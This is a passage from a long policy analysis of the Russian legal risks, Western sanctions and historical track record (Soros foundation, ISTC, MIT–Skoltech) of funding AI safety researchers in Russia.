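Collecting certain information about the military can also lead to the status, even if none of it is secret. In November 2026 the FSB expanded the list of such information. According to Meduza's *Russia’s FSB expands list of sensitive information* (2026), the list now includes cooperation between defence companies and weapons developers, and the foreign-made components that defence companies use. RBC reported that passing on such information in circumstances that threaten national security could also count as criminal cooperation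 with a foreign state. In *Rozrost Lewiatana. Nowe uprawnienia Federalnej Służby Bezpieczeństwa FR* (2026), the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw adds that in special cases the charge could be treason.

This makes some AI safety topics much more dangerous than others. Governance researchers often study where AI chips go and who uses them. Bondar could count the foreign parts in Russian drones from Washington without legal trouble, but someone who did the same count in Moscow on a foreign grant would be collecting information that is on the FSB's list. A study of how Alibaba's Qwen represents false statements would not involve collecting any of that information.

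The best-known Russian case of foreign-agent status in science involved the Dynasty Foundation, which a Russian, Dmitry Zimin, funded with his own money. Zimin, who founded the mobile phone company VimpelCom, created the foundation in the early 2000s. It paid for fellowships for young physicists and mathematicians, public lectures and popular science books, and had planned to spend more than 400 million roubles (about $8 million) in 2015. In May of that year the justice ministry put it on the register of foreign agents.

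To label Dynasty a foreign agent under the rules of the time, the ministry had to show that the foundation received foreign funding and engaged in political activity. Zimin kept his fortune in accounts abroad, so the ministry treated his donations as foreign. It based the claim of political activity mainly on Dynasty's support for Liberal Mission, a foundation that organised lectures and publications on politics and society, rather than on Dynasty's science programmes. Scientists protested and members of the president's human rights council objected, but a court fined Dynasty 300,000 roubles for failing to register voluntarily. Zimin refused to keep giving money under that label, and in July Dynasty's council decided to close the foundation.

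That June, Putin gave a more general reason for distrusting science funders. He complained to his science council that foreign foundations went through Russian schools like a vacuum cleaner, hooked talented pupils on grants and took them abroad. Dynasty mostly helped people do science in Russia, so the complaint described it poorly. But Oliver Habryka's interest in moving talent out of Russia suggests that the complaint would be fairly accurate about some AI safety funding.

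Dynasty's grantees lost their funding but did not become foreign agents themselves, mainly because the law in 2015 covered only organisations. The ministry can now also designate individuals who receive the money.

### Undesirable organisations

The Prosecutor General can ban a foreign organisation as "undesirable" on the grounds that it threatens Russia's constitutional order, defence or security. The organisation gets no hearing before the decision. Russia banned Yale in July 2025, the University of California, Berkeley, in March 2026 and Stanford in April 2026. Berkeley and Stanford matter most here because both have groups that work on AI safety, including Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

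Suppose one of the three researchers in Moscow began writing a paper with a group at Berkeley in January 2026, when this was legal. If the researcher continues after the ban, a court can treat this as taking part in the activities of an undesirable organisation. A first offence brings a fine of 5,000 to 15,000 roubles, less than $200. The fine matters mostly because a second offence within a year can be a crime with a sentence of up to four years.

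Someone who organises a Russian branch of a Berkeley project, or sends money to the university, can face criminal charges without first being fined. The law also covers what Russian citizens do abroad, so a Russian doctoral student at Stanford has to consider the legal risk before visiting family in Moscow.

It is unclear exactly where participation begins. On any reasonable reading, a salary from Stanford or Berkeley surely counts, while reading a Stanford paper or downloading software from Berkeley's website does not. Unpaid joint authorship is harder to classify. Institutions tend to respond to this uncertainty by ending the relationship. When Russia banned Bard College, an American liberal arts college, in 2021, St Petersburg State University ended a partnership with it of more than twenty years.

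The bans do not extend to other organisations in the same city. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is in Berkeley but is a separate charity, and a foundation doesn't become undesirable because it also funds a group at Stanford. However, a foundation that is not on any of the lists when it signs a two-year grant may be on one before the grant ends. *Their Minds Only Work Backward in Time* (Starost, 2026), an article based on interviews with five researchers, quotes one whose employer objected to an event with an organisation that had no special status. Two weeks after the event, the authorities declared the organisation a foreign agent.

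The authorities may also cite foreign grants in treason cases, which are much more serious. In September 2026 Vedomosti reported the FSB's account of a Russian and Canadian citizen, convicted of treason, who had received more than €2 million from 12 undesirable organisations. The FSB said he had trained leaders of national movements, so the case had little in common with research.

### Treason and the limits of permission

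Treason under Russian law includes passing secrets, but also giving financial, technical, advisory or "other" help to a foreign state or organisation in activities against Russia's security, even if no secrets are involved. The minimum sentence is twelve years. Since 2022, a separate crime of confidential cooperation with foreigners, with a maximum sentence of eight years, has covered people who agree to help but have not yet done so.

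Interpretability research on an open Chinese model would be an implausible basis for either charge. Testing GigaChat for weaknesses would be a more plausible one if government offices used the model and the team sent a list of its faults to a funder in California. An investigator could describe the list as help in attacking state systems. This is speculation, but the wording of the offence allows such an argument.

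The cases that frighten Russian scientists most involve a group in Novosibirsk who studied hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). Charter 97 names five people from the Siberian Branch of the Russian Academy of Sciences who faced treason charges: Anatoly Maslov, Alexander Shiplyuk, Dmitry Kolker, Valery Zvegintsev and Vladislav Galkin. Investigators accused several of them of passing information to China, which Russia considers a friendly country. Kolker, a laser physicist, had terminal pancreatic cancer and died within days of his arrest. In May 2024 a court sentenced Maslov, then 77, to 14 years.

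Many of the scientists accused in Russian treason and state-secrets cases had asked for permission before talking to foreigners. Russian institutes have long had a "first department", which guards secrets, and expert committees that certify that a paper or talk contains none. T-invariant writes that in nearly all of these cases, such committees had explicitly approved the contacts. Investigators ignored the certificates, but did not charge the committees with helping traitors.

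Dmitry Dubrovsky, a sociologist and historian, told Starost that a certificate counts for little because only an expert with FSB clearance can testify on whether information is secret. The prosecution supplies that expert, and the defence cannot find another to disagree. A defence lawyer in the Novosibirsk cases told the BBC that experts sometimes treat nearly textbook-level information as secret.

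While the approval law was still a bill, some members of the Academy hoped that permission from the FSB itself would give researchers more protection. T-invariant found that many scholars privately welcomed the bill because they thought an agency that had approved a project could hardly prosecute the researchers for it later. T-invariant's sources doubted that this would work, and the economist Andrei Yakovlev called the idea of protection "illusory". Alexander Kostinsky, a physicist, argued that the FSB had little reason to want the law, because unclear rules make it easier to single out individuals and because the bill provided no additional staff to review projects.

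Nothing in the published rules gives an approved project immunity, and the system is too new for anyone to know how a court would treat an approval. The optimists do have a point about incentives, since an officer who signed an approval would look foolish if a colleague then arrested the applicant. Valeria Vetoshkina of the human rights project OVD-Info raised a different problem in comments to the outlet Takie Dela, which Russian Life summarised. Defence lawyers could at least point to the old certificates, but once the FSB's approval is required, a scientist who works without it will have an even weaker defence.

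### How often this happens

Several of the researchers Starost interviewed, including some at state institutes, insist there is no mass persecution of scientists as a profession. They say working conditions have not fundamentally changed for civilian researchers without access to secrets. A mathematics professor whom Starost calls Andrei knows of no one without such access who went to prison for treason merely for dealing with foreigners.

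This is only a handful of people, and the scientists who felt most threatened have often left. But Starost's article appeared on the website of an opposition think tank, which had no obvious reason to make Russia look safer than it is. T-invariant's chronicle of persecuted scientists also gives the claim some support. By May 2026 it contained 94 names, including people who had only received fines or foreign-agent status. That is fewer than three in every ten thousand of Russia's roughly 340,000 researchers.

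The true number is certainly higher, because many treason cases are so secret that even the defendants' names are not public. The risk is also unlikely to be equal for all researchers. Someone who studies beetles and has never been abroad faces almost none, but no one has a figure for the much smaller group of researchers with American funders. Conditions are also getting worse. Pervy Otdel, a human rights organisation, estimates that Russian courts now imprison two people every day for treason or espionage, more in a month than in all of 2022, though most of them are not scientists.

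Andrei thinks that many prosecutions of scientists are really disputes over money or punishment for political views. As an example of a dispute over money, he cites the case of Oleg Kabov, a physicist in Novosibirsk who received 26.8 million roubles from the science ministry in 2014 to build a prototype cooling system. Investigators accused Kabov of never building it, falsifying reports and taking back 7 million roubles that he had paid to staff as bonuses. None of the staff confirmed this in court. The local FSB office employed a former member of Kabov's laboratory who had left after a quarrel, and many colleagues believe that this person wanted to remove a competitor.

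Kabov's money came from the Russian state, so avoiding foreign grants would not have helped him. Dubrovsky points out that state grants often arrive in late November for work due in December, which forces laboratories to borrow between budgets and break financial rules. Many scientists now avoid state money for that reason. A foreign foundation that pays on time might reduce this danger, although a rival with a friend in the FSB could easily portray a foreign grant as sinister.

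Researchers seem to get into trouble more often for their political views than for their research. The Moscow Times, citing the outlet Mediazona, reported in October 2026 that within a year the FSB had opened at least three criminal cases against researchers and lecturers in and around Moscow over past transfers to Alexei Navalny's organisations. In Starost's article, Andrei mentions Leonid Kats, who faced charges over a donation to a charity for Ukrainian children. Such cases matter to a movement whose members give to charity on principle. A Russian who donated to Ukrainian relief in 2022 may face more legal risk from that donation than from publishing a paper on neural networks.

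Most pressure stops well short of prison. Meduza's *Russian academics signed an anti-war letter four years ago* (2026) summarises T-invariant's reporting on a blacklist at St Petersburg State University. The university put employees it considered unreliable on a yellow or red list, and several lost their jobs when their contracts expired. A former IT employee, who called the blacklist a "traffic light", had registered on Smart Voting, a website Navalny's team ran to coordinate votes against the ruling party. People could get off the blacklist by donating to a fund for Russian soldiers or lecturing for a pro-government society.

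An interpretability researcher in Moscow therefore looks unlikely to be imprisoned in any given year if they have no access to secrets, no political record and no partner at a banned university. Losing a contract seems more likely. Both judgements rest on a few known cases, and neither would hold for someone who studies military AI.

### Who bears the risk

The foundation in the earlier example can lose its $200,000, but nobody at its office in California or London faces twelve years in a penal colony if the grant goes wrong. Russia could also ban the foundation, which would embarrass it and endanger its other Russian grantees, and its staff might have to stop travelling there. Staff with Russian citizenship or relatives in the country would have more serious worries.

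Even a small chance of such a sentence amounts to a large expected harm. Suppose that each of the three researchers had a one in a thousand chance per year of receiving a twelve-year sentence because of the grant. Over two years, there would be a 0.6% chance that one of them goes to prison, or an average of about 26 days in prison per grant of this kind. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and the real one might be ten times lower or higher. A foundation that considers only its own losses would ignore this harm, since there would still be a 99.4% chance that none of the researchers goes to prison.

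A foundation has good reason to ask researchers before refusing on their behalf, because they are adults who know Russia better than any foundation does and may accept the danger for work they care about. But they cannot consent to risks that the foundation knows about and they don't. The foundation knows which other groups it funds, whether it takes money from a government, and whether it will publish the grantees' names. A team of three may also have little other income, which makes it harder to turn the money down.

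Secrecy offers only partial protection. The researchers could ask the foundation not to publish the grant, as some recipients of the Long-Term Future Fund have done. But if the FSB found out, an unpublished grant would look more like confidential cooperation with foreigners than a published one would.

A foundation that becomes nervous, or that sanctions prevent from paying, can end most of its exposure in a day by cancelling the next transfer, but the researcher remains exposed because the earlier payments stay in bank records. Meduza reported that in 2026 an FSB officer questioned a scholar in the Urals about an anti-war letter from four years earlier. The scholar said that removing the signature now would be pointless, and the officer produced a printout of the web page as it had looked in spring 2022.

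## Sanctions and research-security rules on the funder's side

A foundation in the United States, Britain or the EU can usually pay a researcher in Moscow without breaking its own country's law if neither the researcher nor the researcher's bank is on a sanctions list. Paying the researcher's institute is much harder and may be a crime. The lists change every few months, so a funder has to check them before each transfer, not only when it approves the grant.

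### Institutions on the lists

The strongest American measure is blocking by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a blocked organisation, and they need a licence or an exemption to deal with the organisation. According to the US Department of State's *Imposing Additional Costs on Russia for Its Continued War Against Ukraine* (2022), they may not provide funds, goods or services to a blocked organisation or for its benefit, or receive any from it. The ban therefore covers charitable gifts as well as purchases.

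The United States and Britain froze Sber's assets in April 2022, and the EU followed in July. All three freezes still seem to be in place, but sanctions on a bank of Sber's size would be an obvious subject for peace negotiations, so a funder should not rely on an old sanctions check.

Skoltech has been on the US sanctions list since 2 August 2022, when the United States also blocked the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), a leading Russian technical university. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* still showed Skoltech in September 2026. MIPT was still on the list in April 2026, according to Base's *Federal State Institution of Higher Vocational Education*, a page that compiles official data. Britain has also frozen MIPT's assets. The EU's measure against MIPT appears to restrict exports but not payments, so a private foundation in Berlin may be freer to fund it than one in London.

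The official reasons for these listings suggest which institutions might be next. The State Department accused MIPT of developing drones for the Russian military. It listed Skoltech for operating in Russia's technology sector, and mentioned its ties to arms makers only as "additional information". Lursoft's *Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology* reproduces Britain's reason for listing MIPT, which is that it benefits from or supports the government as a state-affiliated body. That reason would fit almost any Russian state university, including those not yet listed.

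Organisations can also fall under sanctions because of who owns them. Under the American 50 percent rule, if blocked persons directly or indirectly own half or more of an organisation, it is blocked too, even if it is not on any list. OFAC (2018) explains that a smaller stake does not block the company, but does block payments to the sanctioned owner, such as dividends.

OpenSanctions' *Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology*, an entry in a database that many compliance departments use, lists Russia's science ministry as MIPT's owner and marks the ministry as sanctioned. If the United States had blocked the ministry, the 50 percent rule would probably cover most Russian state universities. The United States apparently has not done so, since it keeps listing universities individually, but a bank clerk who sees the mark may not realize this.

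AIRI, a non-profit institute in Moscow that depends on Sber for money and computers, is a harder case. The American rule is based on ownership, and AIRI has no shareholders. The British and EU rules also cover control, so a lawyer in London would probably advise against a grant that a lawyer in New York might allow. The New York lawyer would still have to consider whether the grant benefits Sber.

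### Technology, services and information

The United States, Britain and the EU all restrict exports of advanced processors to anyone in Russia, even recipients that are not on any list. According to Free Russia Foundation's *Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology*, the American restrictions on Skoltech cover every item under US export control, and the US government's stated policy is to refuse licences.

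A funder could try to get around this by renting computers abroad for the team, but the EU adopted a ban on much of this in October 2025. Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) describes a ban on providing the Russian government or Russian entities with high-performance computing, including access to graphics processors. The ban also covers access to AI models and to platforms for training, fine-tuning or running them. It took effect on 25 November 2025, according to the law firm Ashurst, which adds that any service to the Russian government now needs prior authorisation. A private individual is not an "entity", so an EU funder can probably still rent a graphics card for one researcher at home, but probably not if the researcher uses it for an institute's project.

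American sanctions restrict information much less. OFAC (2026) confirms that they exempt ordinary travel and imports and exports of "information or informational materials". A Californian team can therefore read a paper from Skoltech and repeat its experiments. But OFAC has long interpreted the information exemption as covering only material that already exists, so it does not allow an American to commission a new paper from a blocked institute, which is more or less what a research grant does.

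Charities have exemptions too, mainly for humanitarian aid, education, civil society and similar work. A free course for Russian students might qualify as education. Research on the internal workings of a language model is harder to fit into these categories. A foundation that wanted to rely on an exemption for such research would be wise to ask OFAC for a specific licence first.

### The Moscow grant in three versions

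The rules treat the hypothetical $200,000 grant to three interpretability researchers in Moscow differently depending on who receives the money and where.

An American foundation may not pay the institute anything without a licence if the institute is blocked. If the institute is an unlisted state university, the foundation may be able to pay the stipends and overheads, but not send the processors. Public money from the EU or its member states is mostly unavailable, because EU law bars such support for bodies that the Russian state owns or controls. The project might also need approval from the FSB, which is under American sanctions. OFAC's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions* lists a licence for certain transactions with the FSB, but that licence was meant mainly for permits to import and use information technology. An American foundation should leave any application for FSB approval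 to the institute and pay none of the application's costs.

The foundation could instead pay the $140,000 in stipends directly to the researchers as individuals. Working for a blocked institute does not make a person blocked, and American law has no general ban on giving money to Russians. The ban on new investment in Russia covers money committed in the hope of a return, which a funder making a grant does not seek. But a grant "for the benefit of" a blocked employer is illegal even if the employer never touches the money. The three researchers have a fairly good case that the project is their own if they work on it in the evenings on a rented computer, but a much weaker one if they use the institute's machines during working hours and list the institute on the paper.

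If one of the three emigrates to Belgrade and resigns from the institute, most of the legal problem disappears, because these sanctions depend on lists, employers and location much more than on citizenship. The funder can then pay a salary and rent computers, but it should make sure that the researcher has resigned and isn't still working remotely for Moscow. In the United States, giving a Russian citizen controlled technology can count as an export to Russia, but work intended for open publication is generally outside that rule.

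### Banks that refuse lawful payments

Even a lawful grant may not reach a researcher in Russia. Many Russians keep their money at Sber or another blocked bank, and most large Russian banks are under some kind of sanction. The foundation's own bank or an intermediary bank can also refuse the transfer.

Refusing a transfer is often rational for a bank. Suppose the bank earns $25 on a transfer that has a one in ten thousand chance (an invented figure) of leading to a $350,000 fine, which is close to the American civil maximum for a small payment. The expected fine is $35, so the bank loses money on average even though the payment is almost certainly legal. American civil penalties do not require intent, so a bank can be fined heavily for an honest mistake. Checking the transfer properly would cost far more than $25.

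Banks outside the United States also have reason to be careful, because OFAC's entry for Skoltech includes a warning of "secondary sanctions risk". A foreign bank that handles significant transactions for Skoltech can lose access to the American financial system. A bank in Armenia or Kazakhstan is unlikely to take that risk for a stipend of $23,000 a year, and it may refuse any payment from a Western foundation to a Russian scientist without checking who the employer is.

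The foundation can reason the same way. A legal opinion may cost as much as several months of a researcher's stipend, so the board may prefer to fund someone in Toronto.

### The AI safety grant that fell through

The Russian researcher who lost an AI safety grant in March 2022 may have lost it because of this kind of caution. The Effective Altruism Forum user who publicised the case blamed sanctions, but readers disagreed about whether the law had required the cancellation or the funder had been too cautious. Only the forum thread documents the case, and it does not name the researcher's employer or the bank.

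"SEE", the legal entity behind the grant, was probably Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a Californian charity that hosts other people's projects, so American law would have applied. By mid-March 2022 the United States had blocked several Russian banks, but not yet Sber, MIPT or Skoltech, and it did not ban new investment until April. No general American rule prohibited a grant to an ordinary Russian citizen. The law could still have required the cancellation if the researcher used one of the blocked banks or worked for an arms maker. If neither was true, the charity or its bank probably did more than the law required.

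This was less clear at the time, because new sanctions were appearing every few days and a small charity could not know whether next week's list would include the researcher's institute. The charity's request that the researcher return the unspent money is harder to defend. Russia had just restricted transfers abroad, so repayment might have caused the researcher legal trouble at home, and letting the researcher keep the money would not obviously have helped the Russian state. The charity dropped the request.

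### MIT and Skoltech

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's partnership with Skoltech is the best-documented case of a Western institution leaving a Russian research project. The money went in the opposite direction from that of a foreign grant, because Russia paid MIT. According to Reif, in *Responding to the tragedy in Ukraine*, the university joined at the Russian government's invitation and in consultation with the US State Department, at a time when Washington was trying to "reset" relations with Moscow. (Rafael Reif was MIT's president.)

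Under the October 2011 contract, MIT would receive $302.5 million, with $150.5 million for developing Skoltech's curriculum and $152 million for MIT's "own development" (GBH News, *MIT extends Russian tech partnership despite scrutiny from feds*, 2020). An academic advisory board at Skolkovo, the innovation centre that Skoltech belongs to, twice objected to the deal and called it a "useless waste of money" (Reiter, *‘There’s plenty of idiots on both sides of the Atlantic’*, 2022). Former staff disagree about the deal's value. One told Reiter that the Americans only lent their logo, while Victor Lempitsky, who led Skoltech's computer vision group, said some people at MIT took part in research and helped write courses.

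Later payments are less clear. The College Fix's *MIT accepted over $51 million from Russian foundation later deemed security risk* cites US Education Department data listing $51.5 million in gifts from the Skolkovo Foundation between 2014 and 2016, and a $30 million contract with an unnamed Russian source in December 2019. MIT renewed the partnership for five years that same month and refused to disclose the price, so the $30 million may well be for the renewal.

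Critics had warned MIT for years about its partnership with the Skolkovo Foundation. In 2014 an FBI official in Boston wrote publicly that the foundation might give the Russian government access to sensitive research and to technology with military uses. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned Viktor Vekselberg, the billionaire who headed the foundation, and MIT removed him from its board of trustees. MIT renewed the partnership in 2019, three months after the Education Department started investigating whether the university had properly reported its Russian funding.

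Bruce Tidor, an MIT professor involved in the programme, replied that all its research was open and publishable. Openness is a good answer to the charge of stealing secrets, but it does nothing to stop Russia from learning how American scientists turn research into products, which was the broader concern of Michael Carpenter, a former White House director for Russia. Sonnenfeld, Jain and Tian (2022), in *MIT’s retreat from a Russian research partnership*, add that the work covered artificial intelligence and semiconductor manufacturing, and that some MIT faculty privately admitted the line between pure and military research was blurred. None of these critics named a technology that Russia had obtained through the partnership.

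MIT gave notice on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion began. According to Sonnenfeld and colleagues, a senior administrator had defended its review of such projects little more than 24 hours earlier. MIT and Skoltech had nine three-year joint projects, each about halfway through, according to Interfax's *MIT, Skoltech terminate cooperation over Ukrainian situation* (2022). Reif acknowledged that the decision directly affected the MIT scientists who led the projects, as well as their students and postdocs. He promised that the students could finish their research and that the postdocs would get help moving to other projects.

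Leaving Skoltech later would have been worse for MIT, because when the United States blocked Skoltech in August 2022, it allowed only until 1 September to wind down existing dealings (TASS, *US Treasury blacklists Skolkovo Foundation*, 2022). MIT was careful even with the programme's old web pages, which it keeps as they were on 22 August 2022 and describes as "informational materials", the phrase from the sanctions exemption (MIT, 2022).

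Skoltech lost much more than MIT did, though MIT's departure was not the only cause. By early November 2022, 35 partner companies had left. A researcher at Skoltech's AI centre told Reiter that projects with companies such as Bosch, Samsung and Huawei had each brought in about $100,000 a year, and that the money was running out. The biologist Konstantin Severinov and 16 other American faculty members left after the August sanctions. Severinov believed that an American who stayed risked a $250,000 fine or five years in prison. The maximum penalty for a wilful violation is higher, at $1 million and 20 years, though prosecutors would be unlikely to seek anything close to that for teaching biology.

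### The American guidance of June 2022

After MIT's exit and before the sanctions on Skoltech, the White House set out its policy on scientific ties with Russia. It let agencies finish projects begun before the invasion, but not start new ones with government-affiliated institutes or their staff. It also told agencies to limit contact with the heads of such institutes and with anyone who had publicly supported the invasion.

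The guidance let private institutions decide for themselves, so it did not prohibit foundations from funding anyone. But many American universities depend on federal money. Venable's *White House Announces Intention to Curtail Scientific and Technological Cooperation with Russia* (2022) warned recipients of federal grants that the policy could affect them, and Stony Brook University's *Russia Guidance* presents the policy to staff alongside the binding sanctions and export rules. A professor who reads such a page could reasonably conclude that all cooperation is forbidden.

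Under Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law, the US Defense Department keeps a list of foreign institutions that it considers a security concern, and MIPT is on it. An American interpretability group that shares a project with MIPT could therefore lose the department's funding, even if no money goes to Russia.

### Who the bans hurt

Many scientists argue that broad bans hurt independent researchers more than the Russian state. Skoltech's experience partly supports them. Several of the people who left had foreign passports, international reputations and little enthusiasm for the war. The institute survived and has since won one of the state's large grants for AI centres. Mikhail Lebedev, who resigned because of the sanctions, had been working on robotic aids for stroke patients, which was not the kind of research the sanctions were meant to stop.

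However, the effects of the sanctions are difficult to separate from those of everything else that happened that year. Lempitsky told Reiter that things "were already bad on February 24", and many students fled in September to avoid the draft. The state also lost some research capacity, as one laboratory could not repair its mass spectrometer because the manufacturer had left Russia. The Skolkovo Foundation insisted that the sanctions had no influence on its operations (Interfax, *U.S. sanctions against Skolkovo not to apply to residents*). Skoltech's president was probably more honest when he told staff that the losses might be substantial, since he had good reason to reassure them (Kuleshov, 2022, *President’s address*).

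Independent researchers can also be useful to a government they dislike. Evgeny Makedonsky, a Ukrainian mathematician who left Skoltech for Germany, told Reiter that his presence at Skoltech had helped the regime "paint a desirable picture". A foreign grant to a respected safety researcher at a state institute could do the same.

The argument is much stronger against refusals that the law does not require. At the start of the war, several Skoltech graduate students were at Durham University in England to work on crystals. Durham ended its collaborations with Russian organisations, and a couple of months later the students had to leave. Dmitry Gilyarov, a molecular biologist at the John Innes Centre in Norwich, gave them laboratory space. The same British sanctions law applied to both institutions. The students made their crystals, but the national facility that was supposed to analyse them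 refused samples from a team with Russian scientists.

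## Whether the money serves its purpose: foreign-funded science in Russia since 1992

A grant can be legal and reach the right bank account but still pay for something the funder did not want. Foreign governments and foundations have funded a great deal of science in Russia since 1992, almost none of it in AI safety. Studies of some of these programmes by auditors and economists show fairly precisely who got the money and, less certainly, what difference it made.

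### Diversion, fraud and fungibility

Diversion is the use of a grant's money, equipment or results for a purpose the funder did not approve. If the institute in Moscow lets Sber train GigaChat on the foundation's processors, it has diverted them. It has also committed fraud if it deceives the foundation, for example by reporting that the interpretability team ran experiments on the processors every night. A director who tells the foundation about the loan has still diverted the processors but has not defrauded anyone.

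Auditors can catch diversion by finding money or equipment where it should not be. In the 1990s the Cultural Initiative, one of financier George Soros's Russian foundations, fired several employees after auditors found $14 million improperly held in small Russian banks, according to The Moscow Times' *US Will Not Fund Soros Project*.

Fungibility is much harder to detect, because an institute can move its own money elsewhere and still produce genuine receipts for everything the grant paid for.

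Suppose the institute keeps 20% of the hypothetical $200,000 grant for overheads, instead of the $20,000 in the original budget, so that $160,000 reaches the team. (Grants from Russia's state science foundations typically carried overheads of 15–20% around 2001, according to Dezhina and Graham (2002), in *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*.) Suppose also that the institute had planned to spend $120,000 of its own money on the team's safety research, and withdraws $80,000 of this when the grant arrives. Spending on safety work then grows by only $80,000, while the institute has $120,000 for other uses, made up of the $40,000 in overheads and the $80,000 it withdrew.

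In general, if *G* is the grant, *r* the overhead rate and *w* the support that the institute withdraws:

Growth in safety work = G(1 − r) − w

Money available for other uses = rG + w

| Assumption | Overheads | Withdrawn | Growth in safety work | Available for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $40,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| Overheads of 10% | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
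| Foundation pays the researchers directly | $0 | $80,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Institute withdraws nothing | $40,000 | $0 | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| Institute withdraws all its support | $40,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |

In the starting case, the foundation pays $2.50 for each additional dollar of safety research. Negotiating lower overheads helps a little, but the result depends much more on what the institute does with its own money. The calculation is also somewhat unfair to the institute, because it leaves out the cost of hosting a team. If $30,000 of the overheads pays for the team's electricity, offices and accounting, only $90,000 is free for other uses.

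If an institute never meant to pay for safety research, a foreign grant cannot replace its own spending on it. This may well be true of alignment, which Russia's national research programme rated lower on commercial promise than explainability. But a funder cannot observe what the institute would have done without the grant. It can ask for past budgets, though a director who expected foreign money may have cut the team's support a year earlier.

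### Soros and the scientists

In December 1992 Soros announced that he would give $100 million to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. The state had paid for nearly all Soviet science and could no longer afford to. Dezhina and Graham describe how foreign scientists had been carrying cash into the country and handing it out at conferences, because there was almost no legal way to send it.

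Soros's International Science Foundation was meant to bypass the Soviet hierarchy, in which senior scientists received money and passed it on to junior colleagues (Goodman, in *Noted Researchers Laud Donation To Russian Science*). Its first programme paid $500, about a year's salary, to any applicant in basic science who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Applicants had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, had worked abroad for no more than three months in 1992 and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. The foundation paid roughly $13 million to over 26,000 people, and took only four months from announcement to payment.

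Because the eligibility rule was simple, Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, could measure the grant's effect by comparing scientists who had just enough papers to qualify with those who fell just short. The two groups should have been similar in most other ways, so any later difference between them probably came from the grant. Ganguli estimates that the $500 more than doubled recipients' publications and led some to stay in science, particularly in poorer places outside Moscow. These estimates apply only to scientists near the cut-off, who had published about three papers in five years, so even doubling their output added only a few papers.

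The foundation could hardly check whether recipients did the research they had promised, and many later said they had spent the money on subsistence. Soros wanted to keep scientists in science, so a grant spent on food still served its purpose if the recipient stayed at the laboratory. A funder with a narrower aim, such as a study of deception in language models, could not be as flexible about how a grantee used the money.

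Foreign grants probably freed up little money for other uses at first, because institutes had so little of their own to divert. Federal spending on civilian science had already fallen from 1.03% of national output in 1991 to 0.54% in 1992, before the foundation had paid anyone, according to figures Dezhina and Graham collected. The National Academies reported that at the Ioffe Institute, a leading physics institute in St Petersburg, salaries rose from 25% of spending in 1991 to 65% in 1995, while research and equipment fell from 40–50% to 5–7%. International programmes supplied 30% of the institute's income in 1995. However, federal spending kept falling, to 0.28% of output in 1998, and foreign money may have made further cuts easier for the government.

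For larger grants, the foundation used outside reviewers. More than 200 American and European scientists helped choose about 900 projects, worth $45–50 million in total (Webb, in *Societies Aid In Large Scale Effort To Support Russian Science*). In 1994 and 1995 the foundation's spending equalled about 13% of what Russia spent on basic research.

The money had a mixed effect on emigration. Ganguli finds that the $500 grants seem to have discouraged emigration, but only from Moscow. A $1,000 supplement for the research teams of the most cited scientists may have encouraged the team leaders to emigrate, perhaps because it kept them productive enough to interest employers abroad. In 1995 almost a quarter of grantees thought the programmes prevented emigration, but by 1998 nearly all thought the programmes could at most delay it.

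Soros had always meant the foundation to be temporary and hoped other donors would replace it with more permanent support. Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that they did not. The foundation closed in 1996. Dezhina and Graham say it had spent about $130 million, while Ganguli mentions reports of over $250 million.

### The science centre in Moscow

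The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) had a narrower purpose, which was to keep scientists who had built weapons of mass destruction for the Soviet Union from selling their knowledge to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create it, and from 1994 it paid these scientists for civilian research.

Its safeguards were much stricter than Soros's. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how they worked. (GAO is the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.)

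- The centre paid scientists through their personal bank accounts. A senior weapons scientist earned $20–22 a day tax-free, when the average Russian wage was about $4.
- Institutes could receive at most 10% of a project's cost for overheads.
- At least once during each project, the centre's staff spent a day at the institute, interviewed scientists confidentially and checked timesheets against financial reports.
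- Auditors from the US Defense Department carried out another 84 audits in 1999 and 2000, and took technical experts along on 44 of them.

Most of the irregularities this system caught were small. One scientist in Ukraine, where a sister centre used similar rules, charged for days spent in hospital and later repaid the money. At one Russian institute, some scientists could not show they had worked the hours they claimed, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute solved the problem. Many others had copied the planned hours onto their timesheets, and technical experts often concluded that these scientists had worked more hours than they charged for.

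The auditors could not see what the scientists did when they were not working on the funded projects. In 2000, 75% of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for 100 days or fewer, out of a possible 220. The agreements did not forbid them to work on Russian nuclear weapons on other days. A grant could therefore pay for 100 days of cancer research and help an institute keep a warhead designer on its staff for the remaining 120. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) reports that the centre's officials acknowledged that grants did not always support scientists full-time.

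American officials did consider this danger. They reviewed each proposal for military uses and once rejected one for a rocket to launch several satellites, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also weighed the risk of sustaining a weapons institute that might otherwise have shrunk. But in China Daily's *Russia abandons $1B Western aid to weapons program* (2011), Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, says that the centre's support for the institutes probably undid whatever good the centre did.

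It is hard to tell whether Sokolski was right. Glenn Schweitzer, the centre's first executive director, says more than 30,000 former weapons scientists took part and believes it greatly reduced the threat (Schweitzer (2012), in *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center*). But that figure does not show how many would have gone to Iran without the money. GAO told Congress in November 2001, in testimony also titled *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, that success was hard to demonstrate because Russia limited access and scientists' motives were difficult to judge. The best evidence in the programmes' favour may be Ball and Gerber's 2002–2003 survey of Russian scientists, which Ganguli cites. It suggests that Western assistance made scientists less likely to work for hostile states or terrorists, though it measured only what they said they would do.

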